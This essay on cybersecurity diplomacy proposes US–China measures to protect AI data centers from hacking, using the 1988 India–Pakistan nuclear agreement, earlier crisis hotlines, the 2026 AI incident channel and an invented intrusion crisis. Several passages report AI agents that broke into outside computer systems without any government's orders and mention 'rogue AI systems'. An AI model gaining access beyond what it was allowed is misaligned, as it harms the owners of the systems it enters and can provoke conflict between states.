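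The agreement's effect is hard to judge. Mehmood found no confirmed case of India or Pakistan deliberately attacking the other's nuclear sites, but he concedes that outsiders cannot check secret war plans. Fear of retaliation and fallout might have been enough to hold both states back. Akhtar and Neog credit the agreement's narrow scope for its long life, and failed attempts to widen it support their view. In 1994 and 1998 India proposed adding cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused because it relied on threatening such targets to offset India's larger army, whereas the existing agreement did not require either state to give up something it depended on.

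### What carries over to data centers

The United States and China could copy the core of the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan. They would ban deliberate damage and exchange a list of covered facilities each year, without inspections. Like the 1988 agreement, the pledge would not cover spying, so it would be easier to keep but would not protect model weights. Mehmood suggests that India and Pakistan extend their ban to disruptive cyberattacks on nuclear sites and discuss whether to tolerate espionage that does not prepare such an attack. This comes close to a pledge against both damage and pre-positioning.

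Parts of the 1988 ban on attacks against nuclear sites in India and Pakistan would not transfer to AI facilities. Governments control those nuclear sites, while private companies own most AI facilities and may not want their government to describe them to a rival. Some AI facilities are also in third countries. The 1988 ban protects installations "in the other country", so the same wording would not have covered Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

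Data centers change faster than reactors. Developers rent computing from several providers and can move a training run from one site to another, so a list of protected sites drawn up in January could be out of date by March. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan requires each country to report changes to its list of nuclear facilities, but those lists change far less often.

The greatest difficulty is that a list of protected facilities could help hackers more than it helps bombers. Satellites can already find a large data center, so its coordinates give away little. A hacker needs to know its network addresses, its suppliers and the remote connections its technicians use. Listing these so that foreign hackers could avoid them would also show them what to attack. If the details were blurred, as India and Pakistan do with coordinates, a hacker could claim not to have recognized a protected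 network. It would be safer to name the site and its owner, and to have the pledge cover whatever systems run it.

India and Pakistan also appear to have relaxed the air defenses around their nuclear sites after 1988. An AI developer could not relax its security in the same way, because criminals and other states would not be parties to the deal. A wrecked data center also would not spread fallout across a border, so an attacker would have less to fear from a successful attack.

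### A draft package

A small package for AI facilities, which no known agreement contains, could consist of five commitments between two governments:

1. Each names an official contact for every major AI laboratory in its country.
2. Each gives the other a yearly list of protected sites, and both agree on types of site that are protected without being listed.
3. Each gives notice when a protected site loses most of its computing power for more than a day.
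4. Each investigates a suspected intrusion from its territory when the other asks, and reports back by a fixed date.
5. Both take part in a joint exercise once a year.

Governments could adopt the package without a pledge. The list would identify the places where a government would treat an intrusion as especially serious and, if there were a pledge, would also define what the pledge covers.

Naming a contact requires little more than keeping an official on duty at all times. Washington and Beijing were both wary of contact points in companies, so the contact should be a government official who can reach the laboratory's head of security within minutes. Publishing names would invite impostors and malicious emails, so the governments could exchange job titles and a way to verify messages. Test messages like the UN's would show whether anyone answers. If an AI agent run by an American company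 broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders from any official, a warning from Washington within the hour would make Beijing less likely to mistake the break-in for a government attack.

A list of protected sites reveals which ones a government values most, and leaving out a known site could make others suspect that it does secret military work. Protecting types of site instead of named sites reduces both problems. For example, the governments could protect every data center that draws more than 100 megawatts, a threshold that outsiders can roughly check. The pledge would then cover new data centers as soon as they grew large enough. Laboratories' offices use little electricity, so governments would still have to name them. Agreeing on the list would take some diplomatic effort and many arguments with companies. Its main use is to prevent a hacking unit from breaking into an ordinary cloud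 provider without knowing that a laboratory trains its models there. The victim would probably take such an intrusion for a deliberate strike on its AI program.

States could notify each other of outages at large AI data centers. Otherwise, a rival that monitors power use might see a site go dark and conclude that the developer had moved its chips to a hidden project or was preparing for war. A notice of planned maintenance would correct that impression. After an unexplained failure, a notice could state that the operator suspects a cooling fault, so that the rival does not prepare for retaliation. India and Pakistan already exchange similar notices. Their 1991 agreement requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major military exercises, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026), and India invoked another of its articles when two warships collided in September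 2026.

This is the riskiest of the five commitments, because a saboteur would learn from the notice whether an attack had worked. Attackers seek out that information. General Chauhan said that Pakistan was still searching for satellite images of damage to Indian targets days after the 2025 fighting ended. Notices should therefore give the site and the expected length of the outage, but not the cause or extent of the damage. Developers would also dislike telling competitors that a training run had stopped, so their government would have to keep the notices confidential.

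Under a commitment to investigate intrusions into AI facilities on request, states would have a deadline, which UN norm (h) on requests for help does not set. Unlike the norm, the commitment would also cover these facilities whether or not a government had classed them as critical. The investigating state has to spend police time and may have to expose a criminal whom its own intelligence service employs. The victim has to hand over some evidence, such as the addresses of the servers the intruder used, and a guilty state would learn from it what the victim had detected. Requests should therefore contain only what an investigator needs to start work. The commitment helps most when a victim blames a government for something a criminal did. If a government investigates its own spies and clears them, the result proves little, although repeated late or empty answers would be a reason for suspicion.

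Officials from both governments could hold a one-day exercise on an invented case, such as a cooling failure at a data center during a dispute over Taiwan. Each side would have to decide whom to call, what to ask and how long to wait for an answer. The exercise takes some officials' time and reveals who makes decisions and how quickly, so the company and its network should be fictional to avoid revealing more. In a real crisis, a slow reply could look like guilt, but officials who had practiced would know that the other side needs, say, six hours to get an answer approved.

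Dominioni's account of the UN talks suggests an order for these steps. States agreed on the directory first. Proposals for tests and exercises had met little enthusiasm on their own, but they gained support once they were presented as ways to make the directory work. Washington and Beijing could likewise begin with contacts and an exercise, then negotiate the list. Notices of outages and promises to investigate require more trust and reveal more, so they would probably have to come last.

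## Crisis hotlines and the US–China AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced an AI incident channel that would work as a kind of hotline, close to the first step in that package.

### What a hotline can and cannot do

A hotline can carry a question, a denial or a warning within minutes. The recipient knows that the other government sent and authorized the message. The exchange is private, so a leader can ask an awkward question without looking weak at home.

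A hotline cannot prove that an answer given over it is true. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing ordered a certain intrusion, and they ask. Assume that an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time. If Beijing were guilty in 100 of 200 such cases, the officials would hear 195 denials, 95 of them false. A denial would therefore lower the chance they assign to Beijing's guilt only from 50 to about 49 percent.

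Suppose Beijing hands over the records of the server the intruder used. An innocent government might do this 60 percent of the time and a guilty one 20 percent. Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is guilty would then fall from 50 percent to 25 percent. These figures are invented, but a reply should lower suspicion only if a guilty government would be less likely to give it.

### Earlier hotlines

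During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The usual route was too slow, so Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter, and the link opened on August 30. They chose text over speech, which gave translators time to work and left a written record.

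The link proved useful in the Six-Day War. On June 8, 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the ship and told Moscow over the link that they were going only to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Moscow could check Johnson's claim because Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went.

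In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the hotline idea to cyberspace with three communication lines. One connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams, and another connected senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The third used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that had exchanged notices about missiles since 1988.

The Obama administration used the nuclear centers' line on October 31, 2016, eight days before the presidential election. American officials later said the message warned Moscow that the United States had detected malicious activity against its election systems from servers in Russia, and that such interference was unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day and denied the accusation over the same line after the election. The line worked as designed, but hackers had already been leaking stolen emails for months. The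 message may have discouraged Russia from tampering with the vote itself, though nobody can show that it did.

The hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2015, alongside their pledge on commercial theft, had the narrower purpose of letting officials escalate complaints about how the other government had handled requests for help with cybercrime. There is no public account of either government using it in a crisis.

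China's military has sometimes declined American calls when relations were at their worst. On February 4, 2023, the US Air Force shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and its defense ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Regular talks can stop too. The two militaries have met to discuss safety at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. These meetings stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Beijing also broke off talks on climate change and drug trafficking that August, so civilian talks are not necessarily less likely to be suspended than military ones.

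American officials tend to see crisis hotlines as a safety measure that both sides need most when relations are bad, while Beijing has often treated them as a benefit of good relations. Beijing may also fear that a reliable line would make American commanders bolder near its coast. It is therefore uncertain whether the AI channel would stay open in a crisis over Taiwan, however well it works before then.

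### The AI channel in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or using broke into outside computer systems without orders from any government. A state that found such an agent in a sensitive network could easily mistake it for the work of a foreign intelligence service, because the traces would lead to a company in a rival country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Beijing or Washington would then "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

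The two governments had begun to discuss AI before the worst of these incidents. After the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

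On September 20 Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He did not discuss American restrictions on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each government could warn the other about rogue AI systems it had detected anywhere in the world, and about actions by its own autonomous systems that might look like an attack. On September 21 the plan still needed President Trump's approval, according to Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*.

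Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then published what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in the seventh point of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two sides would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House released its fact sheet late on September 25. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes nearly the same wording from the fact sheet, except that it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, instead of "AI".

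Neither the Chinese text nor any published account of the American one includes a promise not to hack AI laboratories or data centers. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists subjects that Bessent thought later talks might cover, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Neither government wants these dangers, but a government may deliberately hack a rival's laboratory, so that subject is much harder to put on the agenda. The closest thing to a pledge in the coverage is a Tom's Hardware report that some analysts hope the two countries might eventually agree to stop AI weapons from targeting critical infrastructure.

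The Chinese text also says that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on the subject met in Washington on November 2 and 3. A military line could matter as much as the AI channel if an intrusion came during a confrontation at sea, because the officers who would have to hold back might never see a message sent through the Treasury.

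Progress on the AI channel was slow after the summit. On October 3, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Washington still planned to propose the notification system. On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), which covered the speech, also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

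Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent described their unwritten agreement on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves unclear whether the agreement covers smaller ones. China's account was broader and vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

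In AsiaOne's report of his remarks, Bessent did not mention a separate session of the dialogue or a date for the channel to open. The exchange promised for November may have been only the presidents' own conversation. In the same interview, he called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

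### What the governments have not published

Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of an "AI incident". Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether it would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

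Chan's threshold is much higher than Triolo's. As AI-run break-ins become common, a rule that covers every unauthorized access could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. A rule based on harm would, like norm (f), miss hidden access and perhaps the theft of model weights.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided possible incidents into two groups: accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. If human hackers broke into an AI laboratory with ordinary tools, the intrusion would fit neither group. "AI incident" most naturally refers to something an AI system does, so the channel might not be meant for such a break-in.

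The governments have also not announced who will staff the channel. Triolo suggested technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent, who led the negotiations, runs the US Treasury, whose officials would need an engineer's help to judge a report about cooling controls. The UN directory of cyber contacts, tested with a 24-hour deadline, is slower than a crisis hotline.

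Private companies will usually know about an incident before their governments do. Triolo argued that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. The Chinese text from September does not mention companies. Triolo also thought the channel could remain useful in times of tension if both sides protect sensitive information. A developer will hesitate to describe a break-in if the description might reach the government that ordered the attack.

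Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations currently allow. That makes the two governments less likely to add a promise about hacking soon, but they could still agree on who answers the line and when to call.

### Forty-eight hours in an invented crisis

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council think tank complained to VOA that there are few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. There are also few for intrusions into AI facilities. Suppose China has begun naval exercises around Taiwan, and American officials fear a blockade. On a Friday evening, engineers at an American AI laboratory find a strange program in the system that controls the cooling pumps of its largest data center. The program can stop the pumps, but so far it has only contacted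 a rented server in Malaysia once a week. Some of its code resembles tools that American agencies associate with a Chinese military unit. The US Navy uses the laboratory's models to plan its supplies.

Without a channel, the engineers spend the night looking for other copies, and the company's lawyers call the FBI at hour 14. The government asks other data centers to search their controls. By hour 20 two have reported suspicious accounts, and one of the accounts turns out to belong to a maintenance contractor. At hour 24 White House officials have to decide what the program means. They cannot rule out that Beijing is about to use it, so they tell an American cyber unit to check that its own access to a Chinese port still works, and the port's security staff notice the login.

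The State Department summons the Chinese ambassador, who knows nothing and has to ask Beijing. At hour 30 the laboratory shuts the site down to clean it. Chinese analysts who track the site's power use notice the shutdown and wonder whether the Americans are protecting their chips before a war. At hour 40 a newspaper reports the discovery, and the Chinese foreign ministry calls the story a smear, a position it cannot easily change later. By hour 48 each government has found the other inside a system that matters in a war and has received only public denials.

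Now suppose that the channel works. The laboratory calls the government at hour 2, because the law requires it to report such a find. Technicians disconnect the cooling controls from the network and run the pumps by hand. At hour 6 an American duty officer sends Beijing the address of the Malaysian server in a written message and asks what Beijing knows about it. The officer warns that Washington would treat a sudden cooling failure at any large American data center as deliberate, and adds that the affected data center will shut down for a day and a half for repairs. This announcement resembles Johnson's message about his aircraft, because Beijing can check it by watching whether the site's power use recovers on time.

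The next steps depend on who planted the program. If a Chinese contractor did it on his own time, the police can question him and Beijing can send his account records by, say, hour 36. If a third country did it, Beijing's denial is true, but Washington cannot tell that it is. Chinese operators could still search their own data centers for the same program, and finding it there would give both governments a reason to suspect someone else.

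If the Chinese military carried out the intrusion, the civilian officials who receive the message may not know. China's leaders would at least learn from the message what their own forces had put at risk. They might deny everything to Washington but quietly order the unit to abandon its access, which would reduce the danger despite the denial.

The channel can fail before anyone uses it if the company reports late. A laboratory may wait because it wants to understand the program first, or because it worries about its customers, its share price or a government order to stop the training run. If it waits four days, the message to Beijing arrives after the worst 48 hours have passed. The scenario's early report depends on a law with a short deadline and on a company that can recognize a hostile program quickly.

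Without an agreed threshold, officials may also disagree about whether to call. Human hackers planted this program with ordinary tools, and it has not harmed anyone. It would not meet Chan's threshold, and Triolo's trigger would not apply because no AI agent was involved. The American duty officer could spend a day in meetings about whether it is an AI incident, and his Chinese counterpart could reply that he only handles AI matters. The governments could avoid this by agreeing that any intrusion into the power or cooling controls of a large AI data center justifies a call, whoever or whatever carried it out.

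Washington might also withhold its best evidence if that came from American hackers inside the Chinese unit's computers. The message might then say only that Washington was confident, and Beijing would ask for proof that Washington would not give. A safer message would include only what the laboratory found in its own network. But if Washington shared even the server address, the Chinese hackers would stop using the server and American analysts would lose the chance to watch it.

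A false denial is dangerous mainly because a guilty government could trigger the program, or hide others like it, while pretending to investigate. The technicians should therefore disconnect the controls before anyone sends the message. If Washington later proves that Beijing lied, it will also give less weight to Beijing's next denial, even if that one is true.

Beijing might not answer, and Washington could take its silence for guilt. A rule that each side confirms receipt within an hour would reduce that risk without requiring either side to admit anything. In 2016 Russia took a day to confirm receipt and more than a week to send a denial. At that speed, Beijing's confirmation would arrive at about hour 30 of this crisis and its denial the following weekend or later.
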